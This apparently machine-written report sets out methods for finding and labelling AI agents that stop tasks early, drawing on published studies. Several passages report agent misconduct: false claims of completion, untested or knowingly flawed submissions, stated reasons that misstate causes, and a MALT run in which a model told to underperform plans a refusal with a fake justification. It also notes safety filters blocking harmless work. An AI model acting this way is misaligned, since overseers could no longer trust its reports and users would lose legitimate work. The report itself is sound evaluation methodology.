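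Delegation and waiting can cause false alarms. An agent that has started a six-hour training job has little to do until the job finishes, and a main agent may hand most of its work to sub-agents. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed a shadow evaluation in which the main agent started 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the run's approximately 13 million tokens. The main agent's transcript alone would understate how much work was going on.

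Some agents do the opposite and repeat a useless action until the budget runs out. *iOSWorld* tried to detect this by flagging three or more nearly identical actions in a row. The rule was reliable for the open model Qwen3.5, where it found one run with 38 identical swipes. For stronger models, it flagged too many harmless cases, such as scrolling through a long page.

### Phrases

Phrase searches are cheap and work well when a model uses a fixed formula. The institute found "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's. It also found a usage-policy warning from the developer in 31% of B5's transcripts. Such a warning may mean that the provider's filter intervened, so the evaluator should count it separately from refusals in the model's own words. (The institute's summary attributes the 10% and the roughly 30% for policy warnings to two different agents,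 but in the full study both figures belong to B5.)

Keyword searches can miss refusals because models don't always use set phrases. Dubois and colleagues searched cybersecurity transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few refusals. When they read the transcripts, they saw that models refused in many different words and that the wording changed between model generations. Some clear refusals contained none of the three terms. The terms would also flag an agent that apologised for a typing error or reported that a server was "not able" to respond.

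A language model can search for a meaning instead of an exact phrase. The institute had GPT-4.1 check individual messages from the ten unsolved tasks for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". Such statements appeared in 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3. The researchers had not identified B1 as a soft refuser by reading, so the search added to their findings.

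This result is more convincing for A4 than for B5. A4 called tools reliably, which suggests that it kept working. B5 wrote no commentary in more than 75% of its messages, and the institute had told GPT-4.1 to mark empty messages as not containing the statement. B5 rarely wrote that it was giving up, but it could have stopped trying without writing anything.

Early submissions are the largest group of runs that a search for giving-up phrases misses, because the agent usually writes that it has succeeded. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research agents, reports that 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) by ten models in the Claude Code harness ended with a message that the work was complete. An evaluator can search failed runs for claims of completion, but this will also return runs in which the agent made an honest mistake. To find early submissions, it is more useful to look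 at whether the agent checked its work.

### Submission without testing

In programming tasks, an agent that submits without running a test has skipped an obvious check. nilenso looked for such submissions in its SWE-bench Pro data from 2025 by matching the text of each command against a list of rules. GPT-5 ran at least one test step before 379 of its 537 submit actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so before all 656.

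GPT-5 therefore made 158 of its 537 submissions (29%) without a recorded test. The 537 submissions came from 443 runs, so at most 94 were repeats, and between 64 and 158 runs included a submission without a recorded test.

Some of those submissions probably followed a check that nilenso's rules did not count. Programmers often write a short script that reproduces a bug, fix the code, and run the script again to see if the bug is gone. nilenso classifies these runs as reproducing the bug, not as testing. GPT-5 ran such scripts 923 times after editing the code, and Sonnet 4.5 did so 448 times.

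The rules also count a syntax check as a test step, although it shows only that the code is well formed. They count tests run before the agent changed anything, so they would not flag an agent that tested only the original code.

A stricter check would flag any run without a fully passing test after the last edit, but in this data it produces too many false alarms. It would flag 648 of GPT-5's 730 runs, including 218 of the 265 that solved the task. Of the flagged runs, 66% failed, barely more than the 64% failure rate across all GPT-5 runs. Part of the problem is that nilenso's software could identify a clear pass or fail for only 783 of GPT-5's roughly 1,900 test steps.

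The stricter check works somewhat better for Sonnet 4.5, which usually tested its work. It would flag 138 of the model's runs. Of these, 69% failed, compared with 56% of all the model's runs. A missing test is therefore more suspicious when the model normally runs one.

Other kinds of task need a different version of this check. For a web agent, the evaluator can look for answers about a document or video that the agent never opened. *WebArena-Pro* reports agents that answered from a title or nearby text without inspecting the item. For the invoice task, the evaluator could check whether the agent counted the rows before submitting.

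### Search tools

Several free tools can run these checks on large collections of transcripts. The page for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, which the UK AI Security Institute helped build, describes scanners that match text patterns and scanners that ask a language model to read the transcript. Scout accepts logs from Inspect, Claude Code and several other systems. Meridian Labs also provides ready-made scanners for refusals and for "command not found" errors. The error scanner helps rule out candidates, since an agent may have stopped because the test environment lacked a program it needed.

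Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, originally let users describe a behavior, search for it and group the results. Transluce's *Search and clustering* page no longer recommends this as the main method. Its *Analysis Plans* page describes the newer workflow, in which a query selects runs, a language model reads each one separately, and a further step groups the model's findings. An evaluator could select failed runs with more than half the budget left, ask the model what the agent was doing when it stopped, and group the answers by cause.

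Pilditch and colleagues released Transect, which builds on Scout, in October 2026. It places the events of a long run on one timeline, together with token use, sub-agents and labels for what the agent was doing. The timeline can show that an agent abandoned the difficult part of a task but kept working on the rest, which most of the checks above would miss. In the shadow evaluation they analysed, the agents used about 10.7 million tokens on writing and reviewing the paper and about 22,000 on developing ideas for a solution.

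The labels behind that comparison come from a language model and may be wrong. Transect assigned only one activity to each of the main agent's 580 messages, so it could have missed ideas that came up during other work. The same model labelled the messages five times, and all five passes agreed on about 82% of them. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this agreement doesn't show the labels are correct, since the model can make the same mistake five times.

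### Estimating what the search missed

The last step is to read a random sample of the runs that no check flagged. Dubois and colleagues recommend this for any search that reports only positive results. The number of missed early stops is approximately the number of unflagged runs multiplied by the share of early stops in the sample.

Suppose that 1,000 runs failed and the checks flagged 200 of them. The evaluator reads all 200 and confirms 120 early stops, then reads 100 of the other 800 and finds five more. The evaluator therefore estimates that 5% of the 800, or 40 runs, are early stops that the checks missed. This gives an estimated total of 160 early stops, of which the checks found 75%.

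Finding five early stops in a sample of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 11.3%, which corresponds to between 13 and 90 missed runs. The search may therefore have found anywhere from 57% to 90% of the early stops. Even if the sample had contained none, up to 24 could remain, because a common approximation puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the sample size, here 3%.

The institute made no such estimate. It spot-checked both messages that GPT-4.1 had flagged and messages that it had not, and acknowledged that statistical validation would have been better. Its figures for soft refusals could therefore be too low or too high by an unknown amount.

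The random sample should include enough runs from each model to give a separate estimate for each. A search tuned to one model's wording may work poorly on another model, as it did for Dubois and colleagues. If the search finds 90% of one model's early stops and 50% of another's, the second model will appear more persistent than it is.

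## Labelling what happened at the end of a run

After a search has produced candidate runs, someone has to read each one and label how it ended. Published counts range from 32 early stops in 10,919 runs to 16 in 32. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers defined an early stop and chose the runs, so the counts mean little without those definitions and selection rules.

A codebook, or written set of labelling rules, should first cover only what the agent did and leave the cause for a separate step. If the label also named the cause, labellers would have to guess it, and they would probably disagree more often.

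### Writing the rules

A codebook needs a definition, a decision rule and a list of borderline cases. The four conditions from the first section can serve as the definition of an early stop. The decision rule turns them into questions that a reader answers in order, stopping at the first one that settles the label:

1. Did a limit, a software error or the evaluator end the work? Label the run "cut off", "error" or "halted".
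2. Had the agent finished the task? Label it "finished", even if the answer is wrong.
3. Was less than 10% of any budget left when the agent last did useful work? Label it "late stop".
4. Was the task infeasible, or is its feasibility unknown? Label it "infeasible" or "unclear".
5. Did the agent decline to do the work? Label it "refusal to continue".
6. Did the agent present the work as finished? Label it "early submission".
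7. Label any other ending "giving up".

The first question is about the agent's work, which can stop well before the run ends. For example, model B4 in the UK AI Security Institute's study had stopped working long before it hit a limit, so a reader would go on to question 5. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, so evaluators should set it before they read any transcripts, or they may adjust it to suit the results.

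Two readers can still apply these questions differently, so the codebook should list difficult endings and settle each one in advance.

| Ending | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits six of 40 invoice rows and says that the rest are missing | Giving up | It admits that the work is unfinished |
| The agent asks a question in a run with no human present | Giving up | It has stopped working, and nobody can answer |
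| The agent submits a code fix without running the available tests | Early submission | It skipped a check that the task plainly needed |
| The agent tests its fix carefully, but the fix is wrong | Finished | This is an ordinary failure |
| The agent works for 20 steps, then says it should not help | Refusal to continue | It declines the work, although late |

The evaluator also has to decide whether a run can have more than one label. Exclusive labels are easy to report because the shares add up to 100%. But an agent may repeat a failing command 20 times and then submit a guess, and an exclusive scheme records only one of these behaviors. Allowing several labels keeps both, but the shares can then total more than 100%, and annotators may differ in how many labels they assign.

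*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, gives every failed run as many labels as apply and then one primary label. It reports exact agreement on the primary label in 87.5% of cases. The advantage of this design is that an early stop is still counted when the labeller thinks something else mattered more.

### Checking that two readers agree

Two people should label the same runs independently, without discussing them first. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs to which they gave the same label. This share can be high by luck, however, especially when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

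κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose that two readers label 100 failed runs as follows:

| | Reader B: early stop | Reader B: other |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: early stop** | 15 | 5 |
| **Reader A: other** | 5 | 75 |

The two readers agreed on 90 of the 100 runs, and each labelled 20% of the runs "early stop". If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have chosen "early stop" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of runs and "other" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

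Now suppose that early stops are rarer. The readers agree on one early stop and 89 other endings, and each finds five early stops that the other rejects. They still agree on 90 runs, but chance agreement is now about 89% and kappa is only 0.11. They agree on just one of the 11 runs that either reader labelled an early stop. A codebook for rare events should therefore come with kappa, or at least the full table of counts.

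Published codebooks usually reach high agreement only after several rounds of revision. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, three experts labelled 50 runs, clarified the categories they disagreed on, and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round. Kappa will be too high if labellers practise on the runs used to measure it, so the final round should use new runs.

An overall kappa can also be high when one label is unreliable. The AutoResearch codebook has 45 categories, and the published agreement covers all of them together. Premature termination occurred in about 16% of the study's runs, so a sample of 50 would contain only about eight examples. The researchers treat its whole group of categories as less certain because assigning them requires judging the agent's reasoning. An evaluator studying premature termination should calculate kappa for that label alone, on a sample with enough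 positive cases.

### METR's comparison of GPT-4 and o1

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. To see how failures had changed, the researchers sampled 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024. They read each run and assigned it to exactly one category.

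| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Premature task abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or faulty logic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| **All failed runs** | **31** | **32** |

Premature abandonment accounts for 26% of GPT-4's failures and 50% of o1's. Both models are now of historical interest only, but the table illustrates how hard it is to compare such shares.

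The label covers an agent that abandons the task partway and then submits either a nonsensical answer or an unchecked solution. An agent that types in a random string has probably run out of ideas, and in many cases this would count as giving up. An agent that submits a plausible but untested fix has submitted early, and a reminder to run the tests might have made the run succeed. The totals don't separate these two quite different events, so GPT-4's eight cases could be mostly of one kind and o1's 16 mostly of the other.

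The definition also has no budget condition, so some of these agents may have stopped close to a limit. Feasibility is less of a concern, because people had completed every task at least once.

A second difficulty is that the two models failed different tasks. o1 solved more tasks, so the ones it failed were harder, as Kwa and colleagues point out. This alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose both models abandon 20% of the easy tasks they fail and 60% of the hard ones. If GPT-4's sample contained 26 easy tasks and five hard ones, it would have about eight abandonments. If o1's contained eight easy and 24 hard, it would have 16. The table would show o1 abandoning twice as often, even though the models would behave identically on any given task. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that both models failed.

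Exclusive labels also distort the comparison, because when one category shrinks, the shares of the others have to grow. GPT-4 often got stuck in loops and o1 rarely did, which raises o1's share of other failures. Without the runs labelled as repeated actions, abandonment makes up eight of 19 GPT-4 failures (42%) and 16 of 30 o1 failures (53%), and the gap falls from 24 percentage points to 11. Some of GPT-4's loops may also have ended in an unchecked answer, but the table couldn't show this because each run has only one label.

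The samples are also small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the 24-point gap runs from 1 to 47 points. Kwa and colleagues also gave o1 a slightly different scaffold because it struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, which may have affected how readily o1 submitted. They conclude only that the difference may reflect harder tasks or peculiarities of o1, which seems right.

### Why 32 runs in MALT are not a rate

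In October 2025, METR published MALT, a collection of 10,919 labelled transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. It is mainly for testing monitors, the language models that check transcripts for unwanted behavior. Readers could give a run several labels, and some runs must have received more than one, because the published categories contain 1,689 entries for 1,676 runs with an observed behavior.

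One label applies when an agent gives up on a task with ample resources left. This label is closer to this report's definition than Kwa and colleagues' category is, because it includes the budget. In one published example, the agent gave up after using 50.2% of its tokens on a task that humans and other models had completed. The agent also blamed a resource limit, a claim examined in the next section.

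METR lists giving up among the behaviors a sandbagging model might show, but warns that a model may also give up for entirely benign reasons. The label is therefore best read as a description of what happened, even though it appears under the heading of sandbagging.

MALT contains 32 natural examples of giving up, meaning that nobody had instructed the model to behave this way. Dividing 32 by 10,919 gives 0.3%, but this doesn't estimate how often agents give up. The composition of the dataset explains why:

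| Part of the dataset | Runs |
|---|---|
| Natural runs with an observed behavior | 171 |
| Runs in which researchers prompted the behavior | 1,505 |
| Runs that a person reviewed and found benign | 1,014 |
| Runs presumed benign without a manual review | 8,229 |
| **Total** | **10,919** |

METR did not choose these runs at random. It found natural examples of cheating by investigating unusual scores and searching for words such as "hack" and "exploit". An agent that gives up on a hard task usually scores zero, which is not unusual, and has no reason to use those words. The examples of giving up came from earlier labelling work, which had found only a few. Researchers produced the 1,505 prompted runs to get more examples for testing monitors, so these runs enlarge the denominator for reasons unrelated to how often agents quit.

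The presumed benign runs add more uncertainty. METR expects about 6% of these runs, or roughly 490, to be mislabelled. If even a tenth of those were cases of giving up, the total number of such cases would rise from 32 to about 81.

Other denominators don't give a reliable rate either. The 32 runs are 1.2% of all manually reviewed runs and 19% of the natural runs with an observed behavior, but each percentage mainly reflects how METR assembled that part of the dataset. METR says that the label frequencies are not meaningful base rates. An evaluator would have to label a random sample of ordinary runs to estimate a base rate.

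### Teams of agents

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work and exchange messages, so one may end the job while another is still waiting for an answer. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a widely used set of labels for 14 types of failure in such systems. Three readers revised the definitions until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. The researchers then had a language model label 1,642 transcripts. The model matched the experts on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77, so percentage agreement again looks better than kappa.

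Premature termination made up 6.2% of all recorded failures. This is not the share of runs that ended prematurely, because one run can contain several failures. The rate is also out of date, since the early comparison in the paper used GPT-4o and Claude 3.

MAST has another label with a similar name, "unaware of termination conditions", which made up 12.4%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes premature termination as stopping before the task is complete, and the other label as failing to recognise that it is complete. These are nearly opposite errors, so an evaluator shouldn't add them to get a total for "termination problems". The paper also reports percentages for both labels as rates for its own transcripts, but they match MAST's to the decimal place, so they are probably copied and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

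The meaning of the MAST label also depends on the setting. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different parties and keep some information private. It treats "filing with a request outstanding" as equivalent to premature termination. An agent that files a form before its counterpart has replied may have completed every step of its own work. A single-agent test would have no outstanding request to overlook.

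### Research agents in 2026

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026) reports a more recent rate. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted 100 research tasks, and an AI judge labelled all 800 runs. The judge found clear premature termination in 129 runs (16.1%). It flagged another 108 with reservations, and including these would raise the rate to 29.6%.

The rate varied greatly by model:

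| Model | Runs with clear premature termination, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44 |

GPT-5 mini accounts for a third of the cases, and without it the overall rate would be 12.1%. It was the only model that ran in Codex, so the study can't separate the model's tendency to stop from the effect of the scaffold.

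The study defines premature termination as "Giving up or raising exceptions at the first sign of execution friction". Its own example, the four-turn run described in the previous section, doesn't fit this definition well. Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis and then waited for its next instruction. It had met no friction because it had not yet tried to execute anything. The run is clearly an early stop, but the definition, taken literally, excludes it.

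Similar endings also appear under other labels. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 started training a model in the background and ended its turn, relying on a scheduled wake-up that never came. The software shut down the environment before training finished, and the agent delivered no predictions. The study labelled this run an "engineering delivery failure". That category contains 201 runs, including one in which the agent did the work but saved its results in an invalid format. Counting all the early stops would require rereading these runs.

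The scheme gives different labels to runs that the agent ends in much the same way, because each label belongs to exactly one root cause. Premature termination falls under shallow reasoning and delivery failures fall under poor engineering, so the judge has to decide on a cause to choose between them.

One borderline decision would affect the count far more than any of these, namely whether to include runs in which the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the unrevised conclusion anyway. This happened in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%). For example, one agent reported that a simple model for forecasting a building's energy demand had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent noted that the network had almost certainly failed to train and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could easily have retrained the network or added a simpler comparison,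 but it did neither.

If the agent still had time, this was arguably an early submission, since it handed in work it had found to be unfinished. AutoResearch gives such runs a separate label. An evaluator who counted them all as early submissions could report a rate five times as high from the same transcripts.

The study doesn't report how much budget remained when each agent stopped. The researchers acknowledge that pressure from the time and token limits may have contributed to premature termination. The 16.1% may therefore include late stops, which would not count under the rules above.

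### Deciding whether a stop was justified

An evaluator can rarely tell from a single transcript whether the task was feasible, which is the fourth question in the decision rule. The evaluator can learn more by running the agent on two versions of the task that differ only in whether the agent should stop.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 such pairs in *AGENTABSTAIN*. In the first version of each, the agent has everything it needs. The second has a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools that makes it wrong to proceed. The change might remove a necessary detail or make two records contradict each other. A program carried out the required steps to confirm that the first version could be completed. A language model searched the second version for reasons why the agent might be right to proceed. Three people then checked 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98%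 of them as well designed.

An agent scores a point only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that guesses at random would score at most 25%, by stopping half the time.

For the invoice task, the evaluator could make a twin in which 34 of the 40 files are encrypted and no password exists. The two runs can be read together:

| Original task | Encrypted twin | What the pair suggests |
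|---|---|---|
| Completes it | Stops and explains | The agent recognises the obstacle |
| Stops | Stops and explains | The first stop was unjustified, and the second may have been right by luck |
| Completes it | Invents totals | The agent doesn't stop when it should |
| Stops | Invents totals | Both decisions were wrong |

Without the twin, an evaluator can't tell whether an agent that completed the original would also stop when necessary. Each cell should contain several runs, because the same agent may stop in one attempt and continue in the next. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran each task only once per model, which is enough to compute averages over hundreds of tasks but not to judge a single ending.

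Across 17 models, agents went ahead correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and stopped correctly on 59.1% of those they should not. The remaining 19.4% of the feasible tasks is an upper limit on unjustified stops, because it also includes runs in which the agent tried but never carried out the required action. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired score, at 59.5%, followed closely by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini went ahead on 90.5% of feasible tasks, compared with 76.5% for Opus, but Opus stopped on 79.0% of the other tasks, compared with 65.4% for Gemini, an advantage that a benchmark with only feasible tasks would have missed.

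The average paired score also varied with the kind of obstacle. It was 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool but only 28% when two sources of evidence conflicted. Many of the obstacles in AGENTABSTAIN make a task ambiguous or risky, not impossible. An evaluator of difficult technical tasks would therefore need to build twins with the kind of obstacle that agents claim to have met, such as a missing file.

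The scheme also requires the agent to refuse explicitly or ask for clarification. In 17.8% of the runs where stopping was correct, the agent took no harmful action but didn't clearly decline either. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count these as failures because the user learns nothing from them. If they had accepted any halt, the agent would have passed 77.7% of the runs where stopping was correct, instead of 59.9%.

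### One ending under six schemes

Another run from the AutoResearch study shows how much the choice of scheme matters. Qwen3.7-Max had to forecast solar radiation in India. It started its forecasting models in the background, said it would check the results when they were ready, and asked, "What would you like me to focus on next?" With nobody there to answer, the harness ended the session and killed the unfinished job, and the agent scored zero.

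Suppose the task was feasible and most of the agent's four hours remained. The AutoResearch label below was assigned in the study, and the others come from applying each definition literally.

| Scheme | Label | Counts as an early stop? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules above | Giving up | Yes |
| Kwa and colleagues | Other, since the agent submitted no answer | No |
| MALT, by METR | Giving up, plus any other labels that apply | Yes |
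| MAST, by Cemri and colleagues | Premature termination | Yes |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Environment interaction failure | No |
| AGENTABSTAIN, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues | Failure to act on a feasible task | Not separately |

The AutoResearch label reasonably explains the cause, since the agent seems to have mistaken an automated test for a conversation. But it leaves the run out of the count of early stops. If 100 failed runs included ten obvious early stops and ten endings like this one, the early-stop rate would be 20% under three of the schemes but 10% under Kwa and colleagues' categories and the AutoResearch labels. If evaluators publish each run's final message and remaining budget along with its label, others can recount the runs under a different definition.

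## Comparing the reason an agent gives with the likely cause

Agents often explain why they are stopping, and the explanation can be wrong. An agent with half its budget left may write that it has run out of resources. If the evaluator believes it, the obvious fix is to raise a limit the agent never reached. The label doesn't show why the agent stopped either, since it describes only what the agent did.

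### Recording the stated reason and the inferred cause

Evaluators can avoid this mistake by recording the stated reason and the inferred cause of every early stop in separate columns. The stated reason is what the agent said in its messages or visible reasoning about why it stopped. The inferred cause is what the evaluator concludes from logs, comparisons and experiments, and each one needs its evidence and a confidence level recorded with it.

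Suppose the invoice agent from the first section had stopped after six of its 40 invoices and blamed a lack of tokens. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stated reason | "I am almost out of tokens, so I will stop here." |
| Inferred cause | The scaffold showed the agent a budget of 80,000 tokens, but the harness allowed 1 million |
| Evidence | The agent had used 70,000 tokens, and its instructions contain the figure 80,000 |
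| Confidence | Medium, because nobody has rerun the task with the correct figure |

The agent's statement was accurate given the information it had. An evaluator who compared the statement only with the harness's limit would have recorded it as false.

The evaluator should copy the agent's stated reason word for word, because a paraphrase can easily change the claim, for example from "My commands keep timing out" to "I have run out of time". The evaluator should record every reason the agent gives, or "none" if it gives none. Whoever codes the cause should ideally look at the log before reading the agent's explanation, because it is easy to adopt that explanation without noticing.

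Three levels of confidence in the likely cause are probably enough. High confidence requires reruns in which changing only the suspected cause changed the ending. Medium means the log supports the suspected cause and rules out the main alternatives. Low means the evaluator has only what the agent said or a resemblance to other runs. Coders should also be able to record the cause as "unknown", because they will guess if they have to name one.

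### Checking the usual reasons

Most stated reasons contain a claim that the evaluator can check.

| Stated reason | What to check | Common complication |
|---|---|---|
| Out of tokens | Tokens used when the agent stopped, against every token limit | The scaffold may have shown the agent a smaller budget |
| Out of time | The clock, and the time limit on single commands | A command can time out in a run with hours left |
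| Fatigue, or a session that is too long | Error rates early and late in the run | No field in the log corresponds to fatigue |
| Missing files | The file system, with the agent's own permissions | The file may be in a different folder |
| Impossible task | Solutions by other models or people | They may have had better tools or higher limits |
| Against policy | The instructions and the provider's policy text | The provider's filter may have blocked the reply |
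| Task complete | The outcome, such as the number of finished rows | The agent may have judged its own work too kindly |

Token counts need care because an agent and a harness can count differently and report very different amounts left, yet both be right. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives Claude models an advisory token budget for a whole task and a running countdown. The countdown includes each piece of text once, even though the scaffold resends the entire conversation with every request. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens uses 19,000 over three requests. A harness that added up everything sent and received would count about 36,000, and the gap grows quickly in longer runs.

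The countdown is also meant to influence when the agent stops. Anthropic says Claude uses it to set its pace and to finish gracefully as the budget shrinks. If a developer sets a task budget of 64,000 tokens inside a harness that allows 1 million, the agent will probably stop with more than 90% of the harness's budget unused. The log should therefore include both the budget shown to the agent and the harness's limit.

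An agent may cite a policy when it refuses a task that doesn't violate it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to one of the company's 2026 models, the model's safety filters can also block harmless work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The evaluator has to read the policy and check whether the API returned the stop reason "refusal".

Claims of completion are also unreliable because agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when it is plainly mediocre, as Anthropic reports in an engineering post about long-running coding agents. A separate reviewing agent was not much better at first. It found real problems, argued that they were unimportant, and approved the work.

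Fatigue is the hardest reason to check. The evaluator should first find out whether the agent means its own fatigue or the user's. *Claude Is Sending Users to Bed Mid-Session*, a news item, describes reports of Claude telling users that it is late or that they should take a break, which is not evidence that agents tire. An automated run has no user to advise, so an agent that says the same thing there may be repeating a habit from conversation.

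If an agent says that it is itself tired, the closest thing an evaluator can measure is a decline in the quality of its work. Such a decline is possible, since Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as a conversation grows. For the invoice task, the evaluator could compare errors in the first 20 rows with errors in the last 20. A clear increase would fit the agent's statement, but it wouldn't show that the decline made the agent stop.

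### The MALT run that stopped at 50.2%

The clearest published example of an agent giving a doubtful reason for stopping is a run in METR's MALT dataset. The agent had to train a machine-learning model to at least 90% accuracy on validation data and then make predictions for a separate test set. It stopped without making the predictions, with about half its tokens left.

In its final message, the agent listed the approaches it had tried, including different model designs and training techniques. It said that it was "consistently hitting computational timeout limits when trying more sophisticated approaches". Since it hadn't reached 90%, it concluded, it could not go on to the predictions. The message contains several claims. Two facts, the 50.2% token use and the success of other models and people on the same task, bear on them differently:

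| Claim in the message | What the two facts show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried many approaches | Nothing | How many it tried, and how thoroughly |
| It kept hitting timeouts | It still had 49.8% of its tokens | Whether single commands really timed out |
| It could not reach 90% | Others completed the task | Whether this agent could have done so with what remained |
| It could not make predictions without 90% | Nothing | Whether the instructions forbade it |

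The token count shows that the agent had not exhausted its token budget, but the agent never said that it had. "Timeout limits" may refer to the maximum time for a single command, which is unrelated to tokens. If a scaffold stops every command after 10 minutes, a training job that needs 30 minutes will fail every time, even at the start of a run.

A real timeout of this kind would explain why the agent's attempts failed, but not fully why it stopped trying. It could perhaps have run the training in the background or saved its progress between commands. The evaluator therefore has to consider other causes as well:

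- **A learned habit.** If training penalised long runs, a model could have learned to stop whenever progress stalls. The talk of timeouts would then accompany the decision without causing it.
- **A wrong belief about the budget.** The agent may have treated repeated timeouts as a sign that the whole run was nearly over.
- **A strict reading of the instructions.** The agent treated the 90% target as a condition for making any predictions. If it had received credit for weaker predictions, submitting them would have been better than submitting nothing.

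The evaluator could search the tool outputs to see whether commands timed out and how long they had been running. They could then rerun the task with one change at a time: a longer limit for each command, a note stating how much budget remains, or permission to submit predictions below 90%.

Each version needs several runs. Suppose the agent stops early in eight of ten runs under the original conditions and in two of ten with the longer command limit. If the limit had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). If the agent instead stopped early in five of ten runs with the longer limit, the figure would be about 35%, and the evaluator would learn very little.

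Until someone does these reruns, the evaluator should record the inferred cause as "unknown, but not an exhausted token budget". The evaluator can be highly confident that the agent did not exhaust its token budget.

An agent that mentions a limit isn't necessarily about to stop. In one of METR's examples of a benign run, an agent solving a word puzzle found that no word fitted all its clues, referred to "the time constraints", and carried on by making strategic guesses. An evaluator who searched only stopped runs for such phrases would miss cases like this one and overestimate how closely the phrases are associated with stopping.

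### How far to trust each kind of evidence

The agent's final message is the weakest evidence of why it stopped. In one MALT run, researchers told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, and the model planned in its reasoning to write a refusal that would seem to have a legitimate reason. An agent's message can therefore differ from its reasoning, though this example doesn't show how often that happens without such instructions.

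The scaffold's instructions can also influence the message. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, is more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that ask it to say things it knows are false, if it judges the harm to be low. So if an agent blames a lack of time, the evaluator should check whether the instructions said time was short.

#### Visible reasoning

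Visible reasoning is somewhat better evidence than the agent's message, because it can include considerations that the message leaves out. But it is not a complete record of what produced a decision. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These rates don't transfer to agents ending runs, because both models are old and answering a question is a different task, but the results show that reasoning can omit something that changed the answer.

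Evaluators could run a similar test on stopping. Suppose that 30 of 100 runs stop early when the scaffold shows a token countdown, and only 10 of 100 do so without it. The countdown would account for about 20 of the 30 stops. If the agent mentioned the countdown in its reasoning for only five of the 30, it would have left out an important cause for at least 15 of the 20.

Evaluators can't see the full reasoning of some recent models. Claude Fable 5 returns only summaries. Its successor returns empty reasoning blocks by default, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, so an evaluator has to request the summaries or progress updates. Because a summary doesn't record the agent's reasoning word for word, the stated-reason column should say when a sentence comes from one. Published transcripts may also differ from the originals. METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit every reasoning trace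 in MALT to remove signs that researchers had prompted the behavior, although a check of 100 runs found no incorrect edits.

Asking the agent to explain its decision can make the cause harder to identify. If a prompt tells Claude Fable 5 to reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply, a safety filter may refuse the request, and a scaffold with a fallback will pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. The evaluator could then receive Opus 4.8's explanation of a decision that Fable 5 made.

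A safer approach is to ask the agent for evidence. Anthropic recommends instructing Fable 5 to check every progress claim against a tool result from the same session. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. An evaluator could similarly require an agent that stops to name the tool output that shows why it cannot continue. This instruction might change how often the agent stops, so the evaluator shouldn't pool runs with and without it.

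#### Log facts and reruns

The facts in a log don't depend on the agent's account, so they are useful for ruling out causes. A token count can show that the budget was not exhausted, and a directory listing can show that a file the agent reported missing was there. These facts are less useful for identifying the actual cause, because many causes leave the same trace. An agent that stops after three failed commands may have stopped because of the failures, or it may have been about to stop anyway.

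Reruns that change one factor are the best evidence currently available to most evaluators. For example, on complex unattended tasks, Fable 5.1 sometimes ends its turn by describing the next step or asking permission for something the user has already requested. Anthropic suggests a long instruction against this, and says that much of its effect comes from the opening, which tells the model that no user is watching. This suggests that the model stops because it acts as if somebody were there to reply. An evaluator could test this by rerunning the task with only that opening added.

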